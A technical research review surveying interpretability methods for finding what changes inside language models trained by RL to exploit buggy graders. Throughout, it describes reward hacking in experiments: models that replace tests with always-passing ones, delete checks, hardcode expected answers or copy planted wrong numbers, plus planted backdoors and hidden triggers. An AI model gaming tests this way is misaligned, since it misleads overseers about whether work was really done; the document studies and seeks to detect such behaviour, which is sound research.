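Both findings can be true, because rank counts every nonzero term equally, whatever its size. For example, if Δ*W* has 1,000 terms, the first with σ = 10 and the others with σ = 0.1, it has full rank, yet the first term accounts for 91% of its squared size. Rounding alone can produce many such small terms. The enlargement step, however, limits what the test can show. If the first term made up only a tenth of the squared size, the test would multiply it by about 3.2, and success would show that an amplified version of one direction is sufficient. The other terms might still have contributed to the original model's performance.

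Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, went further, freezing all the weights and using RL to train only a vector that the model adds to its residual stream at every token. Earlier work had matched full fine-tuning on mathematics with one such vector per layer. A single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed over half the gap between the original model and the fully trained one.

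That last vector mostly raised the probability that an answer would begin with the word "To". When Sinii and colleagues left the model unchanged and added "To" to the end of each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was smaller. The vector one layer earlier was more complicated, working mainly through the feed-forward part of the final layer and favouring words that continue a calculation.

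These experiments show that a small change can be enough, but not that ordinary RL, which can alter every weight, makes the same change. Still, someone who finds a strong direction after an exploit-rewarding run should check whether it merely makes the model start its answer with the first token of the exploit.

Small weight edits can act like added vectors. Suppose one number in a matrix's input, *x*ⱼ, has nearly the same value *c* for every token. Adding a vector *d* to the column of weights that multiplies *x*ⱼ changes the output by *x*ⱼ*d* ≈ *cd*, which is nearly constant. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found this effect in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model that tends to get stuck in its reasoning. Fine-tuning between 140 and about 140,000 chosen weights raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 15.4% to between 39% and 45.5%, and the edits were concentrated on nearly constant inputs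 in the first three layers. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model worked as well as an edit confined to those inputs. The result shows what small edits can do, but Syed fine-tuned on correct answers, and RL might spread its changes differently. Still, it suggests that the relative size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect.

### A small arithmetic model before and after RL

An experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B compared the weights and the activations from the same run. The researcher used GRPO to train the model to evaluate sums such as 19 + 10 + 2 from left to right. The grader, a program that checked the final number, was sound in this run. Accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.84 when the model always chose its most probable next token, and from 0.50 to 0.89 when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, as in training.

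The weights changed very little, with an average relative change per matrix of about 0.03% and almost no variation between layers. To measure activations, the researcher ran both checkpoints on the same correct answers. The shift in activations was close to zero at the input and grew steadily with depth, reaching about 0.25 at the last layer. In the early and middle layers, the shift was concentrated in a few directions, with one accounting for 40% to 50% of it and five for 60% to 77%.

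To test whether any small weight change would grow like this in a deep network, the researcher added random noise to the original weights, matched to the size of the RL change in every matrix. In the deep layers, the noise moved the activations roughly 100 times less than the RL change did, so the size of the weight change alone can't explain the shift.

The factor of 100 is less remarkable than it looks, however. If a matrix *N* contains random noise and the input *x* has *d* numbers, the change in the output is typically about

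‖*N*‖ ‖*x*‖ / √*d*

because the noise acts in all directions and most inputs line up with few of them. A rank-one change of the same size that lines up perfectly with *x* produces a change of ‖*N*‖ ‖*x*‖, which is √*d* times as large. This model's vectors have about 900 numbers, so that alone could make a factor of 30, and changes that reinforce one another from layer to layer could supply the rest. Almost any training adapts the weights to inputs that the model actually receives. A fairer comparison would therefore use a run with random rewards or a short fine-tuning run of the same size.

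The researcher made this comparison only on the honest run and reports no weight or activation differences for the later exploit run. The figures of 0.03% and 0.25 show how a small RL update can spread through a network. They are not evidence that grader representations grew, or that learning exploits changes a network more or less than honest learning does.

#### The exploit, and a probe that added nothing

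For the exploit experiment, the researcher planted a bug in the grader so that it also accepted the number that results from treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the bug had no effect because the model never produced that number. The researcher then made the sums longer, printed the wrong number in the prompt as a previous attempt's answer, and included a worked example that copied it. Within about five training steps, true accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0 and the exploit rate rose from 0 to 1.

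A probe on the trained model's activations, averaged over the tokens of each answer, separated exploits from honest answers with an AUC of 0.998. The AUC fell to 0.54 with shuffled labels, so the probe had detected a real difference, but the same difference was visible in the output. An exploit consisted only of the number from the prompt, so a program that compared the answer with that number classified every answer correctly. The size of the number alone gave an AUC of 0.98.

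At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the AUC was only 0.565. The researcher concludes that the model decides to copy while writing. This is possible, but the probe can't establish it. If the trained model copies on nearly every prompt, as the training curve suggests, any intention to copy formed before writing would also be present on nearly every prompt, and a probe that relies on differences between prompts would miss it. Comparing activations at the last prompt token before and after training might reveal such a constant change. The experiment had the checkpoints for this comparison, which would take little compute.

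The researcher also tried to produce a less obvious exploit by requiring at least four lines of working. The model could have written plausible steps and then given the wrong number, but it never learned to do this, and its true accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. These results come from single runs of a very small model, and larger models do learn exploits that are harder to spot.

### Reading the average difference

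A shift in activations becomes more informative if researchers can translate it into words. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 pieces of random web text. For each of the first five tokens they average the difference at a middle layer:

δ = average of [*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original)]

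To read this vector, they insert it into the model's activations on a prompt that only repeats words, then see which word the model predicts. They also add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions. The web text had nothing to do with baking, but with a model that had learned false facts about baking, the first method produced words like "Culinary", and the second made the model answer a request for a joke with baking instructions.

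The team tested 33 models that had learned things like false facts, bad medical advice or a secret word. They gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent identified the general subject in 91% of cases after asking the models five questions, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 questions but no activation differences. The method worked about as well when the "before" model was the base model without chat tuning, so the effects of the narrow training were detectable even alongside the much broader changes from chat tuning.

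Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a kind of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can do better by representing baking all the time. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the original model's, predictions of the training texts got worse, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two of three models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace, and the agents mostly failed when half of the data was unrelated text. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace.

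All 33 models learned their behaviour from texts, so it is unclear whether the method would work after RL. Exploit experiments are typically narrow, though. Jose and Stastny, for instance, used only 103 programming problems. Sinii and colleagues also show that a constant vector can produce much of the benefit of RL.

The arithmetic of GRPO gives a reason to expect something weaker, or at least different. Fine-tuning on examples raises the probability of everything in the text, including its subject. In GRPO the advantages within a group add up to zero. If all 16 answers to a problem share some property that contributes the same amount *g* to each answer's gradient, the total push towards it is roughly

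*A*₁*g* + *A*₂*g* + … + *A*₁₆*g* = 0

So training should do little to reinforce "this is a programming problem". It reinforces whatever distinguishes the high-scoring answers from the rest of the group. In a run that rewards exploits, that may be the exploit, though training stops reinforcing it once every answer in the group uses it. If δ is readable after such a run, it may therefore relate more to the exploit than to the subject of the problems.

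Researchers could easily compute δ between an exploit-rewarding run and a robust-grader run on random web text, and see whether words about tests or passing appear. A negative result would mean little, because such text may never activate a representation that the model uses only on tasks with tests. They should therefore repeat the measurement at the end of programming prompts, and check whether any such words reflect the grader or just the vocabulary of those prompts.

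### Confining exploits to weights that researchers can remove

Developers can try to decide before training which weights will be behind an exploit, instead of searching for them afterward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called GRAFT. Developers freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons, FORGET and RETAIN, to the feed-forward part of every layer. A monitor reads each answer during training. If it detects an exploit, the update changes only FORGET, at double strength. Otherwise the update changes both sets. The monitor never alters the reward. After training, the developers remove FORGET.

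The main test used Qwen3-8B on Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle, in which a model can tamper with the test file. The monitor could detect only one exploit, replacing the test with one that always passes. With no countermeasures, the model learned to use that exploit on most problems. When it was penalised for doing so, it instead removed the check that it had used each number once, on about 26% of problems. With GRAFT, the model used exploits on up to 38% of problems while both sets of neurons were in place. After FORGET was removed, the average exploit rate was 1.6%, below the 4.7% from before RL, and the model solved roughly 16 percentage points more puzzles than before RL.

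Removing half of the new neurons might disrupt any learned behaviour, so Ward and colleagues also trained a version in which every answer updated both sets. Removing one set from this version left an exploit rate of about 22%, which shows that directing the updates made a difference.

FORGET seems to encode slightly more than the original trick. With it, the model also cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its programs, which it could not do in the puzzle. The exploit rate was 39.6% with FORGET and 9.9% without it, compared with 11.5% for the original model. But this generalisation depended on the prompt. In four of five variants that looked less like the training prompts, the rate with FORGET was within about two percentage points of the original model's.

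This is good evidence that training can place the responsible weight change in a known location. It isn't evidence that ordinary RL does so, and the evenly spread updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found suggest that it doesn't. The result also doesn't show that the removed weights represent a grader rather than a habit.

What GRAFT does offer is an unusually clean pair of models. Researchers can run the same network on the same prompt with and without FORGET and compute

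*h*(both sets) − *h*(RETAIN only)

The two versions share a training history and differ mainly in whether they exploit. The difference between them should therefore contain less of the general effect of RL than the difference between separate runs. It should still contain some, because FORGET also learns from answers that the monitor doesn't flag.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that the experiments used small models and simple monitors. In the puzzle, the exploits that the monitor couldn't detect never became common, probably because the model was already earning its reward from the detectable one. So that experiment provides little evidence about whether removing FORGET would eliminate such exploits, although tests on a much smaller model in six toy tasks suggest that it sometimes can. If a model produces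 only exploits, RETAIN has no honest answers to learn from. GRAFT also often reduces performance somewhat on the intended task, perhaps because part of the useful learning ends up in FORGET.

### Comparing neurons directly

Weight changes would be much easier to interpret if single neurons had readable meanings. A neuron in the feed-forward part computes one number *a* for each token and adds *aw* to the residual stream, where *w* is a fixed vector. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable, and that it was mostly a misreading to think they mixed unrelated concepts. Most researchers thought so for years, which is a large part of why they train separate dictionaries of features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1%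 or fewer of sampled cases.

If this holds up, it would save researchers a good deal of work. Neuron 2,760 of layer 28 exists in both checkpoints, so they wouldn't have to train a dictionary, worry about its random seed or match its features. They could compare *aw* before and after RL on fixed text and see which neurons had become more active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this for fine-tuned models with hidden triggers and other planted behaviours. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, and that the comparison helped an auditor discover the behaviour. They didn't test exploits learned through RL. If RL also reuses neurons, a run that rewards exploits should mostly affect when existing neurons, such as those for tests and checking, activate.

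However, there may be many neurons to read. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents neurons as sparse and predictable units, but its sparsity figures come from one model, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). That model needed about 8% of the neurons tested on each token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. If a representation of the grader is spread over hundreds of neurons, each slightly more active after RL, it could be hard to find even if every one of those neurons is readable.

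## Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

If RL spreads a grader representation over hundreds of neurons, a learned dictionary might still describe it with a single feature. But training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint produces two unrelated dictionaries, so feature 500 in one may have nothing to do with feature 500 in the other. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both models. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and most work since then has used it to look for features that fine-tuning adds to a model. The thousands of features that first seemed unique to chat models were mostly artefacts of the crosscoder's training loss, and anyone looking for features that a model gains by learning to exploit could mistake similar artefacts for real features.

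### From two activations to one set of features

The researcher runs both models on the same text and records one activation from each model for every token, usually at a middle layer. Call these *h*₀ for the base model and *h*₁ for the tuned model. The encoder combines the pair into a single activation for each feature *j*:

*fⱼ* = ReLU(*uⱼ*·*h*₀ + *vⱼ*·*h*₁ + *bⱼ*)

Here *uⱼ* and *vⱼ* are learned vectors, *bⱼ* is a learned number, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same feature activations:

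*ĥ*₀ = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + … + a constant vector

*ĥ*₁ = *f*₁*q*₁ + *f*₂*q*₂ + … + a constant vector

Suppose a feature for automated tests has an activation of 6 on the token "assert", with *p* = (0.5, 0) and *q* = (1, 0). It contributes (3, 0) to the base model's reconstruction and (6, 0) to the tuned model's. Because the two models share the activation, a crosscoder can represent a concept as stronger in one model on average, but not as active in one model and absent from the other on this particular token.

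Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the original training loss, which the crosscoder minimises on average over the tokens:

‖*h*₀ − *ĥ*₀‖² + ‖*h*₁ − *ĥ*₁‖² + λ Σⱼ *fⱼ* (‖*pⱼ*‖ + ‖*qⱼ*‖)

The squared terms measure how badly the crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations. The rest is an L1 sparsity penalty of strength λ, which keeps most features at zero on most tokens. A crosscoder trained with this penalty is called an L1 crosscoder.

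The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors separately, which favours features that belong to one model. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two models' concatenated activations would instead penalise the length of the combined vector, √(‖*p*‖² + ‖*q*‖²). If ‖*q*‖ = 1 and ‖*p*‖ = 0.1, shortening *p* to zero lowers this combined length only from 1.005 to 1, but it lowers the crosscoder's sum from 1.1 to 1, a reduction about 20 times as large. The crosscoder will therefore drop a short base vector unless it clearly improves the reconstruction of the base model.

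### Shared, base-only and tuned-only features

Researchers sort the features by comparing the lengths of their two decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues use this version of the relative decoder norm:

Δ*ⱼ* = ½ [1 + (‖*qⱼ*‖ − ‖*pⱼ*‖) / max(‖*qⱼ*‖, ‖*pⱼ*‖)]

A feature scores 0 if only the base model has a decoder vector for it, 1 if only the tuned model does, and 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long. Features scoring up to 0.1 count as base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and those from 0.9 upwards as tuned-only. The feature for automated tests scores 0.75, so it falls between shared and tuned-only. When the tuned model's vector *q* is longer than the base model's vector *p*, the score is 1 − ‖*p*‖ / (2‖*q*‖), so a tuned-only feature's base vector is at most a fifth as long as its tuned vector.

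Cutoffs from one paper may not suit another because their formulas can differ. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides ‖*q*‖ by ‖*p*‖ + ‖*q*‖, which gives 0.67 for the same feature. Neither formula accounts for direction. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that a shared feature's two vectors most often point in similar directions but sometimes differ widely, which they interpret as the models using the feature differently.

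### How an old feature comes to look new

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder with 73,728 features on layer 13 of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version. It produced 3,176 tuned-only features. The researchers identified two ways the loss could make a feature look tuned-only even though the base model has it too.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a base vector that still has a use. Take a feature whose activation is 1 whenever a concept occurs, and let the concept contribute a length *c* to a model's activation. With a decoder vector of length *n* in the right direction, that model's part of the loss is

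(*c* − *n*)² + λ*n*

which is smallest at *n* = *c* − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, a concept of length 1 in the tuned model gets a vector of length 0.75. If the same concept has a length of 0.2 in the base model, its vector there is zero. The crosscoder then shows a new feature, when tuning has only made an existing one five times as strong.

Latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature) can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. One shared feature with activation α adds α(‖*p*‖ + ‖*q*‖) to the sparsity penalty. The crosscoder could instead use two features with the same activation, one with only the vector *p* and one with only *q*. Together these add α‖*p*‖ + α‖*q*‖, which is the same amount, and they reconstruct both models equally well. The loss is therefore the same either way, so the feature with only *q* may end up on the tuned-only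 list.

Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder, each made up of a tuned-only and a base-only feature with nearly parallel vectors (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, however, the two features were mainly active in different contexts, so the models seem to encode the same concept but use it in different places. The same pattern might appear if RL led a model to represent its grader in more situations than before.

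### Latent scaling

To check whether a tuned-only feature is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues ignore its base vector and measure how well its tuned vector fits the base model's activations. If *fᵢ* is the feature's activation on token *i* and *yᵢ* is the base model's activation there, they look for the multiple β of the feature that minimises the squared error:

Σᵢ ‖β*fᵢq* − *yᵢ*‖² = β²‖*q*‖² Σᵢ *fᵢ*² − 2β Σᵢ *fᵢ*(*q*·*yᵢ*) + Σᵢ ‖*yᵢ*‖²

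Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σᵢ *fᵢ*(*q*·*yᵢ*) / (‖*q*‖² Σᵢ *fᵢ*²)

They repeat the fit with the tuned model's activations and compute the ratio ν = β(base) / β(tuned). A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

Here is an invented case with three tokens and a vector *q* of length 1:

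| Token | Feature activation *f* | Tuned model's activation along *q* | Base model's activation along *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For the tuned model, β = (4×4 + 2×2) / (4² + 2²) = 1. For the base model, β = (4×3 + 2×1) / 20 = 0.7, so ν is 0.7. The base model has the concept at 70% of its strength in the tuned model, even if the crosscoder gave this feature no base vector and hence a relative decoder norm of 1. Latent scaling compares the models only on tokens where the crosscoder's feature is active, so token 3, where it is inactive, doesn't affect the result.

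Researchers can tell which artefact is responsible by applying the same fit separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activation and to the error, which is the part the reconstruction misses. If the feature has no base vector, the two values of β add up to 0.7. If most of the 0.7 comes from the error, the artefact is shrinkage, because the crosscoder has left the concept out of its reconstruction of the base model. If most of it comes from the reconstruction, the artefact is decoupling, because other features already represent the concept there.

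### BatchTopK and what chat tuning adds

Minder and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of *n* tokens, it ranks feature activations by *fⱼ*(‖*pⱼ*‖ + ‖*qⱼ*‖), keeps the *n* × *k* largest and sets the rest to zero, so an average of *k* features are active on each token. This removes the penalty on decoder vector length, which caused the shrinkage. It also makes decoupling wasteful, because two half-features use two of the *n* × *k* places and a shared feature uses only one.

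They compared the two kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models, counting a tuned-only feature as false if ν was above 0.6.

| Starting model | Further training | L1: tuned-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: tuned-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Chat tuning | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat tuning | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Chat tuning | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
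| Gemma 2 2B chat | Medical texts | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL on reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

For Gemma's chat tuning, the proportion of false features fell from 67% to under 1%. The BatchTopK list is much shorter, but it contained more real differences under a strict latent-scaling cutoff of 0.2, with 301 chat-specific features compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder.

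BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared features. It will select a shared feature that lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model over a tuned-only feature that lowers it by 1.0 in the tuned model. When Minder and colleagues selected features separately for each model to avoid this, they got more tuned-only features, but no more that were genuinely chat-specific, and decoupling increased.

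Many of the remaining features are interpretable. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". Another activates when the user states something false. Several relate to refusal but have different triggers. One of these has an activation of about 48 on a remark about disliking French people and zero on a question about building a bomb.

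The team also ran a causal test. They started with the base model's activation, added the contributions of a set *S* of features, and ran the remaining layers of the chat model on the result:

*h*₀ + Σ (over *j* in *S*) *fⱼqⱼ*

They then measured how far the next-token probabilities still were from the chat model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Adding every feature closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens they measured. To see which features were responsible, they took the 3,176 with the highest relative decoder norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them in half. The more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap over those nine tokens, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the relative decoder norm did not help identify the responsible features, but ranking the features by latent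 scaling worked almost as well as BatchTopK.

Nearly 1,600 features therefore passed the causal test as a set, which is weaker evidence about any one of them, such as the feature for false statements. The refusal features have better support, because Dumas and colleagues steered a chat model with features of that kind and made it decline to explain how to make cheese.

The crosscoder also failed to reconstruct part of the chat model's activations, and over full responses, that part closed slightly more of the gap than the crosscoder's features did. A representation that matters for exploits could be in that part and would then be missing from any list of features.

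Chat format explains much of what the crosscoder found. About 40% of the tuned-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing, on those markers alone, the base model's activations with the chat model's worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. An exploit-rewarding run and a robust-grader run that use the same chat format would not differ in this way, so a crosscoder trained on them might find much less.

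### Variants that make differences easier to find

Later versions of the method reserve part of the dictionary for a particular kind of feature. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues wanted to make model-specific features easier to interpret. In Anthropic's models, these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. The team reproduced the higher activity in artificial data with 700 known concepts and 1,024 learned features, but the difference disappeared with 450 concepts and 4,096 features.

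They attribute the problem to features competing for limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty of a model-specific one but improves the reconstruction of both models, so training favors shared features when the dictionary is too small. A model-specific feature then appears only if it covers many situations at once.

To address this, they designed about 10,000 of the 250,000 features to be shared. These features have the same decoder vector in both models and incur only 10% to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they can capture most of what the models have in common. The remaining model-specific features became less frequent and easier to interpret. When the team compared a model with a version that had a hidden trigger for repeating a hateful phrase, about 90% of the model-specific features related to the phrase or the trigger. They describe the work as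 preliminary and kept the L1 penalty, so some of those features could still be artefacts. They also found nearly the same number of model-specific features in each model and could not fully explain why.

Jiralerspong and Bricken developed Dedicated Feature Crosscoders to compare models with different architectures, where researchers can't subtract activations because the vectors may differ in length. The method divides the dictionary into three parts before training. One part can encode and reconstruct only model A's activations, another only model B's, and the third is shared. In a test on artificial data, the method found more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model than earlier crosscoders did, but it generally also produced more false positives.

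They reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. One feature exclusive to Qwen controlled whether it followed the Chinese Communist Party's line, and one exclusive to Llama produced claims of American superiority. When they compared two other models, they unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering against it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text instead of reciting it.

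Most of the features in the exclusive parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Some of the useful ones also depended on the random seed. The feature for the Chinese Communist Party's line appeared in all three runs with a 5% allocation, but the one for American superiority appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken add that "exclusive" describes the representation and not the concept, since Llama certainly has information about the Party. They also warn that the method can work poorly when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. In preliminary tests on such pairs, they found "mirror features", in which the exclusive parts seem to duplicate each other. This is a serious drawback for exploit experiments, because the two models are always closely related.

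Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed their variant for that situation. Narrow fine-tuning makes small, rare changes that contribute little to the reconstruction error, so an ordinary crosscoder gives them hardly any features. Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two activations, and only the features outside the shared part can help to predict it:

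‖(*h*₁ − *h*₀) − Σ (over non-shared *j*) *fⱼ*(*qⱼ* − *pⱼ*)‖²

The training text also includes answers from both models to the same kinds of general prompts, and both models process all of these answers. This makes the effects of fine-tuning appear more often in the data.

Kassem and colleagues tested ten models with planted behaviours, including false beliefs about baking, a secret word, harmful advice, and a fondness for cats learned from lists of numbers. For each model, they took the three non-shared features with the highest relative decoder norms, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most. They found a relevant feature in all ten models, compared with six using the crosscoder with designated shared features and four or five using ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders.

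Many of these features also worked in the base model. The original Llama model correctly disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F, but it agreed once the team added the baking feature to its activations. So the base model's later layers could already use even the feature that stood out most after fine-tuning. That feature's high relative decoder norm does not show that fine-tuning created the mechanism behind it.

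The team checked for false alarms by training a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of a model. The relative decoder norms all stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test was quite easy because identical models produce identical activations. Comparing two robust-grader runs with different seeds would be a harder test.

### What a list of new features can miss

None of the ten models learned its behaviour through RL, and no published paper appears to apply a crosscoder to an exploit-rewarding run, though informal work may exist. The closest evidence comes from RL on ordinary tasks and suggests that crosscoders will find few tuned-only features. For the RL pair in the table above, BatchTopK found none. Only 22 of its features had a latent-scaling ratio below the fairly loose cutoff of 0.6, compared with 2,035 for Gemma's chat tuning.

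In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models from the same base on the same data, some with RL and some on worked examples. Most features were shared in both cases, but training on worked examples quickly produced many specialised features, while RL changed the features less and more gradually. Some of the specialised features are probably artefacts of the L1 crosscoders used in the study, which would affect the counts more than the finding that most features were shared.

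A grader representation will very likely follow this pattern. Pretraining text contains a lot about unit tests, exams and marking schemes, so a base model should already have features for them. RL could make the model use those features far more often without adding any to the tuned-only list.

The formula for the relative decoder norm determines how large an increase the tuned-only list could miss. Suppose a base model represents "an automated test will score this" on 200 prompts, and the tuned model represents it with the same strength on those and 400 others. In the simplest case, one feature covers all 600 prompts. The best-fitting base vector is then a third as long as the tuned vector, because the concept is present in the base model on a third of the prompts. The relative decoder norm is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83, which is below the cutoff of 0.9. A concept that becomes three times as strong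 on the same prompts gets the same score, and it would have to become five times as strong to reach the list. If the representation stays the same and only its effect on the output grows, the score remains at 0.5 however often the model uses an exploit.

The crosscoder might instead learn a separate tuned-only feature for the 400 additional prompts. The change would then appear on the list, but as a new feature rather than an existing one active on more prompts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders provide no way to tell these two cases apart.

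Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, show that RL can considerably change how often shared features are active. They studied a training method in which a small model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. One of their teachers was an RL-trained version of the small model. No feature in their crosscoder belonged mainly to this teacher. Yet on the same text, a feature for the word "Wait" was active 34% less often in the teacher than in the original model, one for "So" and "Therefore" 36% less often, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" 52% more often.

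To measure this, they had to separate the models again after the encoder had combined them. The obvious way is to give the encoder one model's activation and leave the other input empty, but this is unreliable when the models are very similar. If both activations are 5, encoder weights of 1 and 1 produce the same total as weights of 1.9 and 0.1, so training has little reason to prefer either pair. With one input empty, the first model would produce 5 in one case and 9.5 in the other. Yu and colleagues solve this by putting the same model's activation *h* into both inputs. For a crosscoder with two models, that gives

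*fⱼ* = ReLU((*uⱼ* + *vⱼ*)·*h* + *bⱼ*)

which depends only on the sum of the weights, and training does determine the sum. They call this the swap readout. The same approach would let researchers measure how often a grader feature is active before and after an exploit-rewarding run, even if the crosscoder classifies it as shared.

They also found that such shifts can affect behaviour. Fine-tuning a small model on its teacher's answers before this training improved the final result without creating new features. When the team added the change in feature activations from that extra step to a model that had skipped it, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 18.6% to 21.3%. Assigning the same changes to the wrong features lowered accuracy to 15.9%. The improvement is small, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 6 points, but it supports the view that training can work mainly by changing when a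 model uses its existing features.

None of this measures whether a feature has more effect on the output than before. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) comes closer by training crosscoders on several pretraining checkpoints and using gradients to estimate how much ablating each feature would change the model's output. In an RL run that rewards exploits, this kind of estimate could reveal a grader feature that is no more active than before but now has more influence on whether the model cheats.

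By contrast, forcing the dictionary to have exclusive features can make RL's effects look more concentrated than they are. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) applied Dedicated Feature Crosscoders to a 3-billion-parameter model before and after RL taught it to call external tools. Amplifying one exclusive feature to 32 times its normal strength made the RL model choose the correct tool 65 percentage points more often. The best result with an ordinary crosscoder was a gain of 70 points using 33 features, though two features already gave 57.5 points.

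The 65-point gain probably overestimates the effect of steering, because it was the best result from many combinations of features and strengths that the team tried on the same 40 prompts. In the baseline without steering, the RL model chose the correct tool on only 19% of a larger set of prompts, but replacing its activations with a crosscoder's imperfect reconstruction raised this to an average of 50%. This increase is unexplained, and its cause may also account for some of the gain from steering.

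Shportko and colleagues report that their most distinctive exclusive features detected the fixed template of a tool call, not the general idea of using a tool. The same could easily happen with an exploit. A feature exclusive to an exploit-rewarding run might detect only the form of a class whose equality method always returns "true", and encode nothing about a grader. Steering with that feature might well produce more exploits anyway.

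For exploit experiments, it would make sense to train a BatchTopK or Delta crosscoder on text that includes many programming tasks with tests, since a dictionary trained on general text may have few features for graders. Researchers could then use the swap readout to compare the exploit-rewarding run, the robust-grader run and their common starting checkpoint on the same prompts. They should examine the shared features at least as closely as the tuned-only ones. Stage-wise diffing and transcoder adapters are other ways to follow features through training.

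## Carrying one dictionary across checkpoints

Researchers have to train a new crosscoder for every set of models they compare. To avoid this, they can train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the others. Each feature then has the same encoder and direction at every checkpoint, so any change in its activation on the same text comes from the model. But this dictionary can describe a later checkpoint only with features it learned from an earlier one.

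### Checking the fit and ranking the features

Suppose researchers have trained a dictionary on the checkpoint from before RL. They run both checkpoints on the same text and pass each activation *h* through the dictionary, which returns feature activations *fⱼ* and a reconstruction *ĥ*. Before interpreting anything, they check that the dictionary still fits the later checkpoint. A common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

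FVU = Σ ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / Σ ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. They also count how many features are active on a typical token. If either number is much higher after RL, the dictionary fits the later checkpoint badly and its features may no longer mean what they did. If both hold, researchers rank the features by the change in their mean activation:

Δ*ⱼ* = mean of *fⱼ* after RL − mean of *fⱼ* before RL

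Anthropic used a ranking of this kind to study its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A feature's mean activation is the share of tokens on which it is active, multiplied by its average strength on those tokens. The ranking therefore combines two of the meanings of "more prominent", as in this invented example:

| Feature | Before RL | After RL | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer follows | 20% × 5 = 1.00 | 32% × 5 = 1.60 | +0.60 |
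| Unit tests | 10% × 5 = 0.50 | 10% × 8 = 0.80 | +0.30 |
| A program will score this | 1% × 1 = 0.01 | 4% × 1 = 0.04 | +0.03 |

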